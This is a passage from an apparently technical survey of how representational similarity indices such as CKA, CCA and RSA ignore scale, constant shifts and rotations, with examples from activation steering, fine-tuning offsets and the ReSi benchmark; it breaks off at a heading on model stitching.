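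In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a CKA of 0.99 between the middle layers of two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B, although the smaller model scored 24.5 on a set of 500 mathematics problems and the larger one 82.9. A few massive dimensions dominated this CKA value. Other measurements suggest that the middle layers work differently, which the unequal scores alone don't prove. When the researchers translated each layer's activations into next-word predictions, the smaller model's answer emerged gradually over many layers, while the larger model's answer appeared only in the last two. Linear probes could find intermediate sums early in both models, so the two share some content but convert it into an answer at different depths.

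In other models too, much of the variance lies in very few directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction holds 93–94% of the variance at two layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, but only 11% at the final layer. In the image model DINOv2, one direction holds 96%. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with very large activations, one or two directions are enough to account for 50–90% of the variance at some depths, while in models without them, such as Llama-3-8B, it takes hundreds at every depth. CKA scores from different models and layers can therefore summarize very different numbers of directions.

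Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured how much the output depends on the directions with the most variance. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two of the 768 directions hold 90% of the variance. Removing the variation along these two, while keeping their mean, did not make the model's predictions noticeably worse. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. Quemy also found that moving the activations a small distance along the top eight directions changed the predicted word probabilities by 0.12 nats, compared with 0.56 for the same distance along random directions and 6.0 along the directions to which the output is most sensitive. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reports a similar loss in the middle of the same model, where keeping about 95% of the variance raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

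These figures roughly bound what CKA could miss. Quemy reports a participation ratio of 1.4 for this layer. The 766 smaller directions hold at most 10% of the variance, so they contribute at most about 1.4% of the squared norm. Replacing their contents with unrelated numbers of the same variance would still leave CKA with the original layer at 0.98 or higher, but it would ruin the model's predictions, which depend on hundreds of those directions.

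GPT-2 is an extreme case. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, variance is spread over hundreds of directions, and the high-variance directions roughly coincide with those that matter for the output. But the Qwen models also have a middle layer where one direction holds over 90% of the variance. All six models needed 70–90% of the layer's width to keep perplexity within 5% of its original value, whether or not their variance was concentrated.

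Outlier dimensions can still have a function. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes them as implicit biases for attention and notes that removing them can make a model worse. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces outlier dimensions in the last layer of many language models to a heuristic of predicting frequent words. The other dimensions counteract this heuristic when it doesn't fit the context. Quemy kept the mean and removed only the variation, so his result is compatible with this finding if much of the outlier dimensions' effect comes from a nearly constant value. CKA instead subtracts the mean and scores the variation.

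Some researchers now exclude these dimensions from comparisons. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* let the largest direction bypass the autoencoders, so they had to represent only the remaining activity. The share of the 50 most important features that recurred across random seeds rose from 8% to 92% at a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), which uses CKA to train low-precision models, avoids activations taken just before normalization, partly because outliers distort them. Excluding the outliers lets the score respond to the smaller directions, but the score then omits the tendency to predict frequent words and anything else the outlier dimensions contribute.

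## What is hidden in overall scale and constant shifts

Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same positive number preserves their relative sizes along different directions. Adding the same vector to every input's activations preserves the differences between inputs. CKA, CCA and the usual form of RSA with Euclidean distances are unchanged by both operations. Kornblith and colleagues argue at some length that a similarity index should be invariant to rotations, but they write only that they expect it to be invariant to uniform scaling. Whether ignoring scale is reasonable depends on what takes the layer's activations as input.

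### Where overall scale makes no difference

A difference in overall scale does not matter if the activations feed only into a normalization step such as RMSNorm, which divides the scale out. It also does not matter in a ReLU network without biases if only the top class counts. ReLU and the weight matrices both preserve a positive factor $a$, so $f(ax) = a f(x)$. All the class scores (logits) are multiplied by $a$, and the top class stays the same.

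Not every nonlinearity preserves uniform scaling. Softplus, $\log(1 + e^t)$, turns the inputs 1 and −1 into 1.31 and 0.31, a ratio of about 4. If both inputs double, the outputs become 2.13 and 0.13, a ratio of about 17. *Contravariance Theory* allows no scale factor between matched softplus units.

### Softmax, thresholds and sums

Classifiers and language models usually turn their logits into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. For two classes,

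$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}.$$

Logits of $(1, 0)$ give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Tripling them to $(3, 0)$ gives 0.95 and 0.05. The predicted class is the same, but the network is much more confident, and if the second class is correct, the log loss rises from 1.31 to 3.05. If every input's logits triple, CKA between the original and tripled logits is 1.

Confidence matters whenever a model samples its answer. Language models typically scale their logits uniformly before sampling, dividing them by a number called the temperature. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky et al., 2025) reports that the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks with greedy decoding and 14.3% when sampled at a temperature of 1. Because CKA ignores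 uniform scaling, its value between the logits at two different temperatures is 1 on any given text.

Attention heads also use a softmax. If a head divides its attention 73 to 27 between two positions, tripling the length of its queries while leaving its keys unchanged shifts the split to 95 to 5.

Fixed biases act as thresholds, and scaling can push activations across them. Suppose the layer $(3c, s)$ feeds a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 4)$, where $u$ is the activation of the color unit. The input to the ReLU is $3 - 4 = -1$ for red pictures and $-3 - 4 = -7$ for blue ones, so the unit never fires. If the layer's activations double, the input becomes $6 - 4 = 2$ for red pictures and $-6 - 4 = -10$ for blue ones, so the unit fires only for red pictures.

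Scale also matters when a network adds a component's output to something else. Suppose a residual stream carries $3c$ on one axis and a sublayer adds $s$ on another, for a total of $(3c, s)$. If the sublayer's output grows ninefold, the total becomes $(3c, 9s)$. CKA between the two versions of the sublayer's output is 1, but CKA between the two totals is 0.22. A later normalization step can't restore the balance because it rescales the whole total.

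Normalizing a sublayer's input removes the effect of scale on the sublayer's output, but not on the sum of that output and the residual stream. The sublayer adds $f(\mathrm{norm}(x))$ to the stream $x$. If $x$ shrinks to a ninth of its size, the normalized input stays the same and so does the output, which is now nine times as large relative to $x$.

### Why a constant shift leaves the scores at 1

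Let $b$ be the vector added to every row of $X$, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of $n$ ones. The shifted matrix is $X' = X + \mathbf{1}b^\top$. The centering matrix $H$ from the HSIC formula turns $\mathbf{1}$ into zero, so

$$HX' = HX + (H\mathbf{1})\,b^\top = HX.$$

Adding the same vector $b$ to every representation $x_i$ does not change the centered matrix, so linear CKA and CCA compare that matrix with itself and give exactly 1. Euclidean RSA also gives exactly 1, without centering, because $(x_i + b) - (x_j + b) = x_i - x_j$, so every distance stays the same.

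CKA ignores constant shifts by design. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) recounts that Cortes and colleagues introduced the centered index in 2012 because an earlier one, the cosine between uncentered Gram matrices, reacts to shifts in the mean.

Subtracting 2 from the shape unit turns $(3c, s)$ into $(3c, s - 2)$. CKA, CCA and Euclidean RSA between the two layers are all 1, while the uncentered cosine is 0.88. Cosine distances also change. The distance between the red and blue circles falls from 1.8 to 1.0, while the distance between the two squares stays at 1.8. The Pearson correlation between the two cosine-distance RDMs is 0.94. Correlation distance is undefined for the blue circle, because its two activations are now both −3 and have no variance across units.

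Now suppose a ReLU follows. Before the shift, the shape unit's output is 1 for squares and 0 for circles. After it, the unit's input is −1 for squares and −3 for circles, so the ReLU outputs 0 for both and no later layer can recover the shape. Raising the unit's bias by 2 would undo the shift, but the correction has to be made before the ReLU.

Comparing activations after the ReLU can detect the loss of shape, though the score may fall only slightly. The centered activations are then proportional to $(3c, s)$ in the original network and $(3c, 0)$ in the shifted one, as in the earlier example of a missing shape unit, where CKA was 0.994. If color and shape were equally large, CKA would be 0.71. CCA is 1 if the researcher first drops the silent unit, because color is then the only feature left to match.

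### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Researchers often obtain the vector by averaging the activations on texts that have some trait and subtracting the average on texts that don't. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) describes a uniform version that moves every representation by the same amount in the same direction. Centering removes this shift, so if a researcher runs the same text through the steered and unsteered models, CKA and CCA between the two sets of activations at the steered layer are 1, however long the vector is.

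Such vectors can have effects that ordinary readers notice. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered a version of Llama-3-8B toward six emotions and asked 190 people to rate the texts from 0 to 7. The average rating for joy rose from 2.57 without steering to 4.63 at a strength of 0.30, then fell to 3.83 at 0.35, the highest strength in the study. Disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 and fear from 0.85 to 4.80, but surprise did not increase. Steering strength accounted for about 22% of the variance in joy ratings that the other effects in the analysis did not explain. It also strongly affected how comprehensible the texts were.

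Diallo and colleagues added a vector at every layer, so the change was a pure shift only at the first layer. At later layers, the activations also included the effects of earlier shifts on the model's computation.

Steering only the last layer avoids this complication. Sinii and colleagues froze the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector added to the last layer's output. At a sampling temperature of 1, average accuracy on the six benchmarks rose from 14.3% to 29.4%, compared with 43.8% after training all the weights. On the same text, the steered and original models have identical activations at every earlier layer and differ by a constant at the last. CKA between the two models must therefore be 1 at every layer's output, even though accuracy doubled.

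A constant shift can still change the answer for some inputs and not others. Adding 2 to the second logit turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 2)$, which changes the answer, but turns $(4, 0)$ into $(4, 2)$, which doesn't. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector mainly raised the probability that an answer would begin with the word "To". Appending "To" to the prompts of the unsteered model produced about three quarters of the vector's large gain in accuracy.

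In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for each layer instead. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 1.08% to 70.36%, close to the 76.49% achieved by training all the weights. Part of this gain may come from learning the answer format, because the model earned a reward only if it put its answer in a box.

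A researcher could report the length of the shift next to the CKA score, but length alone predicts the effect poorly. It has to be judged relative to the size of the activations, as in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which sets the length of its steering vectors as a multiple of each model's typical residual-stream length. Even then, some behaviors are easier to steer than others. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviors and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the average activation difference and steering success.

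### Constant offsets from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller dataset, can produce similar shifts without anyone adding a vector. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each fine-tuned model and its original, and averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

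These averages revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. When the researchers translated them into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words related to that topic. An AI agent that had access to the results and could ask the models up to five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

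The offset also affected the models' predictions. In three fine-tuned models, Minder and colleagues replaced the activations along the offset's direction with those of the original model. The models then predicted their training documents less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. The researchers interpret the offset as a form of overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the offset, and broad training on chat data left little or no trace of one, so these results don't apply to fine-tuning in general.

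If each row of an activation matrix comes from the same token position in a different text, centering removes the average difference that the agent relied on. Differences between individual texts remain and could still lower CKA. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) treats a CKA of 1 between a model and its fine-tuned version as a sign that the representation is unchanged, but the score would also be 1 if fine-tuning had added the same vector to every activation.

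In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a single layer of Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to existing weights. In one task, the model learned to choose risky options and could then describe itself as risk-seeking. The vectors this correction added at different tokens almost always lay along the same line, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Their lengths could vary, so the correction was not necessarily a constant shift. But on the tasks without a hidden trigger, a fixed vector trained from scratch worked as well as LoRA or better.

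### How later layers transform a shift

A linear map turns a constant shift into another constant shift, because $(X + \mathbf{1}b^\top)W = XW + \mathbf{1}(b^\top W)$. An attention head's weighted average also preserves a constant shift in its values, because the attention weights sum to 1. CKA between the shifted and unshifted representations stays at 1 through these steps. CKA can detect the shift only if normalization, a feed-forward nonlinearity or a change in the attention weights makes its effect depend on the input.

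Sinii and colleagues measured how quickly a constant shift stops being constant. They added a vector at one layer and compared each token's shift at later layers with the average shift at the same layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.8 one layer later and stayed above 0.3 at all later layers. At a cosine of 0.8, 36% of a shift's squared length lies outside the common direction, so the shift is no longer the same for every token.

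CKA may still react weakly. Usama and Chang prove that a small change $E$ to a centered matrix $X$ lowers linear CKA by at most about

$$\frac{2\,\|E\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F}.$$

Here $E$ is the part of the change that remains after centering. If $E$ is a tenth as large as $X$ and the layer's participation ratio is 4, CKA falls by at most about 0.04.

The effect of a shift can also depend heavily on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make their model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. They added the same vector to the final token every time, yet the model behaved correctly on nearly all new examples of the training task. When they restored the original model's attention queries at that token, the trigger stopped working, which suggests that the vector changed where the model attended.

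No published work appears to measure CKA between steered and unsteered models. Usama and Chang propose this as a next step, and predict that steering would push CKA below 0.95 at more layers than any system prompt could. Adding the same vector to every activation can't cause such a drop at the layer where it is added, so any drop would have to appear in later layers.

CKA's insensitivity to constant shifts also complicates their finding that safety instructions have only shallow effects. These instructions pushed CKA below 0.95 at an average of 7.3% of layers, compared with 50.3% for persona instructions. The researchers computed CKA across the tokens of each query, so an instruction that shifted the activations of all of a query's tokens by the same vector would leave the score at 1, because centering removes the shift. Their probes would easily detect such a shift, because they classified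 the difference between activations with and without the instruction. Measuring the average shift directly would show whether the safety instructions had little effect or mainly shifted all of a query's tokens equally.

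## How well the scores track behavior in trained networks

Researchers built many of the counterexamples in the preceding sections by hand, so these examples don't show how reliably higher scores go with more similar behavior in ordinary trained networks. Larger studies have measured this, with mixed results. Some mismatches between score and behavior come from the invariances. Others come from the choice of inputs, because a score compares two networks on one set of inputs, which may not reveal how they differ.

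### What a high score implies about linear readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA measure how closely the best linear readouts of two layers agree, averaged over many decoding tasks.

A decoding task here is a column $z$ of $n$ target values, one per input. Suppose that its entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The least-squares readout of a layer $X$ outputs $Q_X Q_X^\top z$, the projection of the target onto the layer's subspace. The average dot product between the outputs from two layers is

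$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Q_X Q_X^\top z)^\top (Q_Y Q_Y^\top z)\right] = \|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_F^2 = p_1 R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}.$$

CKA corresponds to readouts with a strong penalty $\kappa$ on the squared size of their weights. The best weights are then close to $X^\top z/\kappa$, so the output is close to $Kz/\kappa$, where $K$ is the Gram matrix. The factor $\kappa$ cancels in the normalized average:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Kz)^\top(Lz)\right]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|Kz\|^2\ \mathbb{E}\|Lz\|^2}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F} = \mathrm{CKA}(X, Y).$$

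A moderate penalty on the readout's weights gives the canonical ridge index, which lies between CCA and CKA. A readout restricted to small weights recovers little of a low-variance feature, so such features hardly affect CKA.

A high average similarity doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular task. If a layer has 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and one is replaced with an unrelated feature of the same variance, then CKA, mean CCA and Procrustes similarity between the old and new layers are all 0.99. But no linear readout of the new layer can recover the lost feature. Low variance doesn't explain this failure, because the lost feature had the same variance as every other unit.

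CKA does limit how far the penalized readouts can disagree on any single task. If we scale both Gram matrices to a norm of 1, they are $\sqrt{2(1 - \mathrm{CKA})}$ apart, so for a target of length 1 the two outputs differ by at most that much. At a CKA of 0.99 the limit is 0.14. If one direction holds all the variance, a target along it produces an output of length 1, so a difference of 0.14 is small. If 100 directions share the variance equally, a target along any of them produces an output of length 0.1, and the two outputs can disagree completely within the limit.

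Harvey and colleagues prove a related result, that Procrustes distance sets an upper bound on the distance between the optimal readouts. Layers with similar readouts also have a small Procrustes distance, but only if their participation ratio is low.

All these results concern readouts fitted separately to each layer, so they don't cover a network's existing readers.

### Is a similar representation enough for similar behavior?

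Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, studied the same question in trained networks. Usable information is the information that a restricted class of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract. To measure how much two layers share, they fitted a map from each layer to the other, recorded the fraction of variance each map reconstructed, and took the lower of the two values. They did this for 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers.

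The classical indices agreed well with the reconstructed fraction when the map could only rotate the activations and rescale them uniformly. Across layers of fully connected networks, this fraction accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA, 91% in RSA and 65% in SVCCA. Almudévar and Ortega attribute the lower figure for SVCCA to the directions it discards. The agreement confirms that CKA and RSA measure how well a rotation can turn one layer into another, but it doesn't show whether they track behavior, because the indices and the reconstructed fraction are both computed from activations.

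Almudévar and Ortega used model stitching to measure functional similarity. They passed one network's activations through a fitted map into the remaining layers of another network, and divided the resulting accuracy by the second network's usual accuracy. As the reconstructed fraction approached 1, the probability that this ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. Many pairs with a low reconstructed fraction also had a high ratio. They conclude that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity.

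The "not necessary" part agrees with Braun and colleagues' elephant-shaped layers. Two networks can keep the same information about the task and discard different irrelevant details.

The proof of sufficiency assumes that one layer can be mapped onto the other without loss and that the reader can incorporate the map. A reader with fixed weights can't do this, so it can fail even when the reconstructed fraction is 1, as the color reader did after the earlier 90-degree rotation.

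The proof also doesn't cover a reconstruction that is very good but not exact. If we enlarge the color unit in the earlier pair $(3c, s)$ and $(3c, cs)$ to $10c$, the best affine map, which may stretch and shift the activations, reconstructs 99% of the variance and CKA is 0.9999, but a linear readout of the second layer still can't recover the shape. Enlarging the color unit further brings the reconstructed fraction as close to 1 as we like without improving the readout.

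The trained networks didn't show this problem, perhaps because the test used the classification tasks they had learned, which may depend mainly on high-variance directions. The networks of Lampinen and colleagues, which used a hard feature with little variance, would be a more demanding test. The study also included no transformers.

Stitching often worked in only one direction, which is another difference that a symmetric score can't capture. For example, CKA between $(3c, s)$ and the color-only layer $(3c)$ is 0.994 in either order. A map from $(3c, s)$ to $(3c)$ only has to drop the shape, but no map in the other direction can restore it.

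Whether two networks count as functionally similar also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega took networks trained to distinguish 100 kinds of object and repeated the stitching test with the same objects grouped into 20 broader classes. Functional similarity was almost always at least as high on the broad classes as on the narrow ones.

### Low scores for recurrent networks with shared dynamics

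*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) found that the indices can distinguish between networks that solve a task in much the same way. The study covered 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, combining four recurrent architectures, two nonlinearities, three sizes, four strengths of regularization and 30 random seeds.

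In one task, a network received three streams of occasional $+1$ and $-1$ signals and had to report the latest signal in each. There are eight possible answers, and a typical network stored them as eight stable fixed points, states it stays in until a new signal arrives. Unstable fixed points between them steered the network from one answer to the next. To compare networks, the researchers nudged each one away from every fixed point 100 times and recorded where it ended up, which produced a graph of the transitions between that network's fixed points.

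The graphs were similar across all architectures and nonlinearities, but SVCCA scores grouped the networks by architecture and nonlinearity. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report that CKA grouped them similarly. The contrast is slightly exaggerated because they left out the networks with an unusual number of fixed points, less than 10% of the total.

Whether these low scores are false alarms depends on how detailed a comparison the researcher wants. In another task, the networks had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. All architectures used essentially the same strategy, but the simplest one kept the running total along a single direction, while the more complex ones spread it over several. The arrangement of fixed points also differed between the two nonlinearities. A researcher who cares about these differences would want them to lower the score.

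On the adding task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found cases in which SVCCA similarity was higher between an untrained network and a trained one than between two trained networks with different nonlinearities. The untrained network couldn't do the task, so no level of description justifies this ranking. Making SVCCA invariant to more linear maps would not have prevented the error, because in general no linear map turns the activations of a ReLU network into those of a tanh network.

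### Different features with the same geometry

The more serious problem for inferring mechanism is that networks that use different features can still get high scores. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows that choosing the inputs can produce high scores for such networks.

Their simplest example has two systems that process points in a plane. In one system, the similarity of two points depends on the distance between them, and in the other it depends on the angle between them, measured from the origin. The first data set has two clusters, centered at $(1, 8)$ and $(8, 1)$. These are far apart and lie in different directions, so both systems separate them and the two tables of similarities correlate strongly. The second data set has clusters centered at $(1, 1)$ and $(8, 8)$. These centers are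 exactly as far apart as before but lie in the same direction, so the angle-based system no longer separates the clusters and the correlation is low, even though neither system has changed.

In a more realistic experiment with image classifiers, Dujmović and colleagues started with a network trained normally on ten kinds of object and computed the distances between categories in that network. They then added a single pixel to every image, in a location that revealed the category. They chose the ten locations so that categories close together in the first network also had pixels close together in the image. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances was above 0.9.

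A second network trained on these images learned to rely entirely on the pixel. It classified images perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it, while the first network did equally well either way. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The second network apparently preserved the distances between pixel locations, which matched the first network's distances between categories.

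Two further comparisons show that the score depended on the pixels' locations. The score was much lower when the distances between pixels were unrelated or negatively related to the distances between categories, even though these networks also relied on a pixel. Removing the pixel from the test images also lowered the score. If the networks had learned the same features and differed only in their final classifiers, the pixel's location should not have mattered.

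Dujmović and colleagues call this kind of correlation a second-order confound, because it links the distances between categories rather than the features. Balloons and light bulbs, for example, are similar in both shape and glossiness, and a dog differs from them in both. A system that responds only to glossiness and one that responds only to shape could therefore have similar RDMs.

The same method worked with brain recordings. The researchers added a small white patch to 3,200 images in eight categories, positioning it according to distances measured in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in object recognition. A network that relied on the patch matched the monkeys' recordings as well as a normally trained network did. This shows only that such a match is possible, because the patch positions were based on the same distances the network later had to match.

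In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues positioned the pixels by hand, without using brain data. The locations followed the hierarchy of the categories, with animate things apart from inanimate ones, humans apart from animals, and faces apart from bodies. The network that relied on these pixels matched human brain scans as well as a normally trained network did, while random locations gave a significantly lower score. Colors and textures in natural images may follow the same hierarchy. The researchers call the resulting error "not just possible but also probable", but acknowledge that they haven't shown that such confounds explain any published result.

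According to Dujmović and colleagues, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen think it is useful that RSA ignores how information is spread over neurons, since later decoders that depend on the representational geometry can ignore this too. Dujmović and colleagues agree, but object that RSA also ignores which stimulus features produced the geometry.

One philosophical defense is holism, the view that a representation gets its content from its relations to the system's other representations, not from things in the outside world. By this definition, two systems with the same RDM have the same representations. This may settle how to use the word "representation", but it would also mean that the two classifiers have the same representations on images with the pixel and different ones on images without it. The definition also wouldn't help a neuroscientist find out whether the brain recognizes objects by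 shape or by glossiness.

Dujmović and colleagues object to the inference, not to RSA itself. They endorse comparing a measured RDM with one built from an explicit hypothesis, such as that an area responds to brightness. They also recommend more varied data sets, controlled changes to the stimuli, and stimuli for which the candidate models make different predictions. They suggest combining RSA with other methods, including CKA, but this helps less with the problem. CKA compares the same geometry on the same inputs, so the same pixel would probably confound it too.

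### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

Changing the inputs can help identify the cause of a false match. If one layer is a rotated copy of another on every input, CKA stays at 1 on any data set, and only a different method can reveal the rotation. If the choice of inputs caused the match, the same index gives a lower score on a better data set, as RSA did when the researchers removed the pixel.

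The two causes can also combine. In the earlier purple-square example, the false match depended on both rotation invariance and the lack of intermediate colors. In the pixel experiment, the invariances made the confound easier to create. RSA is unaffected by rotations, and its rank correlation uses only the order of the distances, so the pixels only had to reproduce that order.

Choosing inputs that hold the dominant feature constant can also compensate for CKA's bias toward high variance. Over all four pictures, the layer $(3c, s)$ and the color-only layer $(3c)$ have a CKA of 0.994. On red pictures alone, the first layer still separates squares from circles, while the second doesn't vary.

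### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of similarity measures. It covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven data sets of graphs, text and images, and five of its six tests use the last hidden layer.

Two of the tests take ten networks that differ only in their random seed and check whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy, or in the probabilities they assign to each answer. Three other tests use groups of networks that the researchers trained differently, and check whether networks from the same group have more similar representations than networks from different groups. The groups differed in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial shortcut indicated the answer, or how much the researchers altered the training inputs. The sixth test checks whether layers further apart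 in a network are less similar.

The table gives one example from each domain, in the order GraphSAGE (graphs), BERT (text) and ResNet-18 (images). The first two rows and the last contain rank correlations, where higher is better. The other rows show how well a measure separates the groups, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.21 if there were four groups of five networks.

| Test | CKA | RSA | SVCCA | Projection-weighted CCA |
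|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 | 0.32, −0.23, 0.06 | 0.01, −0.08, 0.29 | −0.05, −0.33, −0.02 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 | 0.63, 0.44, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.47, 0.21 | 0.38, −0.32, 0.13 |
| Random labels | 0.66, 0.59, 1.00 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.64, 1.00 | 0.44, 0.27, 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.47, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.36, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.32, 0.99 |
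| Altered training inputs | 0.75, 0.61, 0.90 | 0.72, 0.61, 0.98 | 0.67, 0.61, 0.40 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.90 |
| Order of layers | 0.89, 0.96, 0.87 | 0.99, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.44, 0.64, 0.20 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.11 |

The shortcut test comes closest to testing mechanism, and CKA and RSA pass it perfectly for the graph and image networks. The apparent conflict with the pixel experiment comes from a difference in inputs. Klabunde and colleagues recorded activations on test data with random shortcuts, which no longer correlated with the correct answer. A network that relies on the shortcut groups these inputs differently from one that doesn't, and the indices detect the difference. The test was much harder on BERT, where even the best of the 24 measures reached only 0.64.

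The scores track differences in accuracy poorly. Two networks can be equally accurate and make different mistakes, so differences in outputs are a fairer target. CKA does better on these for graphs and text, but even these correlations are uncertain because the 45 pairs in each setting come from only ten networks. For BERT, projection-weighted CCA had a negative correlation, so pairs with higher similarity scores tended to behave more differently.

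No measure performed best on every test, architecture and data set. The next table orders some of the 24 measures by median rank in each domain.

| Measure | Graphs | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| RSA | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| SVCCA | 19 | 8 | 22 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 22 | 17 | 16 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Procrustes without normalization | 5 | 4 | 11 |
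| One-to-one matching of units | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Jaccard similarity | 7 | 12 | 1 |

Distance correlation was the most consistent. It centers and compares tables of distances between inputs. CKA does much the same with squared distances, so very distant pairs have less influence on distance correlation than on CKA. Jaccard similarity, the best measure for images, checks only whether each input has the same nearest neighbors in both networks.

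Comparing the two versions of Procrustes isolates the effect of invariance to scale, because they differ only in whether they first scale each layer to the same overall size. In the BERT example, the version that keeps the size scored 0.86 at separating networks by their share of random labels, compared with 0.49 for the normalized version. Overall scale evidently differed between networks that had learned the task and networks that had memorized noise. But in the GraphSAGE example, keeping the size lowered the correlation with differences in outputs from 0.63 to −0.18.

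Matching units one to one, which is not invariant to rotation, tracked behavior less well than CKA in all three domains. Individual units may vary between random seeds in ways that don't affect behavior, as in the earlier experiments on superposition.

Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns, and that two networks with identical behavior could still work differently inside. An index that detects such a difference could therefore score worse on the benchmark, as it could on the layer-matching test.

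### Comparing several layers at once

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) improved several results on the same benchmark by combining layers. The method turns each layer's similarity matrix into a matrix of probabilities for a random walk that moves more readily between similar inputs. It multiplies the probability matrices from several layers of one network, then compares the product with the other network's, using the formula for CKA or distance correlation. The table shows the rank correlations between the resulting scores and differences in accuracy or outputs.

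| Network and target | CKA | RSA | SVCCA | Multi-layer CKA | Multi-layer distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.08 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| SmolLM2, accuracy | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| BERT, outputs | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| SmolLM2, outputs | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-18, accuracy | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
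| ResNet-101, accuracy | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| VGG11, accuracy | 0.03 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| VGG19, accuracy | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The new measures improve most on standard CKA in tracking the accuracy of BERT and the two VGG networks. The gains are smaller for SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. The new measures do worse than CKA on BERT's outputs and on both ResNets. Khandait and Gerken report mixed results on graphs. They also used different layers for different targets. Layers spread over the whole network worked best for accuracy, and the deepest layers worked best for outputs. This choice of layers may explain part of the gain, since the standard measures used only the last layer.

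The multi-layer measures also did better on Ding and colleagues' hardest task, which compares BERT models that differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The rank correlation between the scores and differences in accuracy rose from 0.24 for the best earlier measure to 0.41 on sentences with antonyms, and from 0.12 to 0.20 on numerical reasoning.

The multi-layer score improves on standard CKA while keeping its invariances. Each layer still enters the calculation only through its centered Gram matrix, so rotating, rescaling or shifting any layer leaves the score unchanged. Some of standard CKA's weak results therefore come from using a single layer rather than from the transformations that CKA ignores.

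## Tests that detect what the three indices ignore

CKA, CCA and RSA use only recorded activations. Other tests feed one network's activations into another network's later layers or compare the networks' weights directly. These tests can detect some of the differences that the three indices ignore, but they have invariances of their own.

### Model stitching

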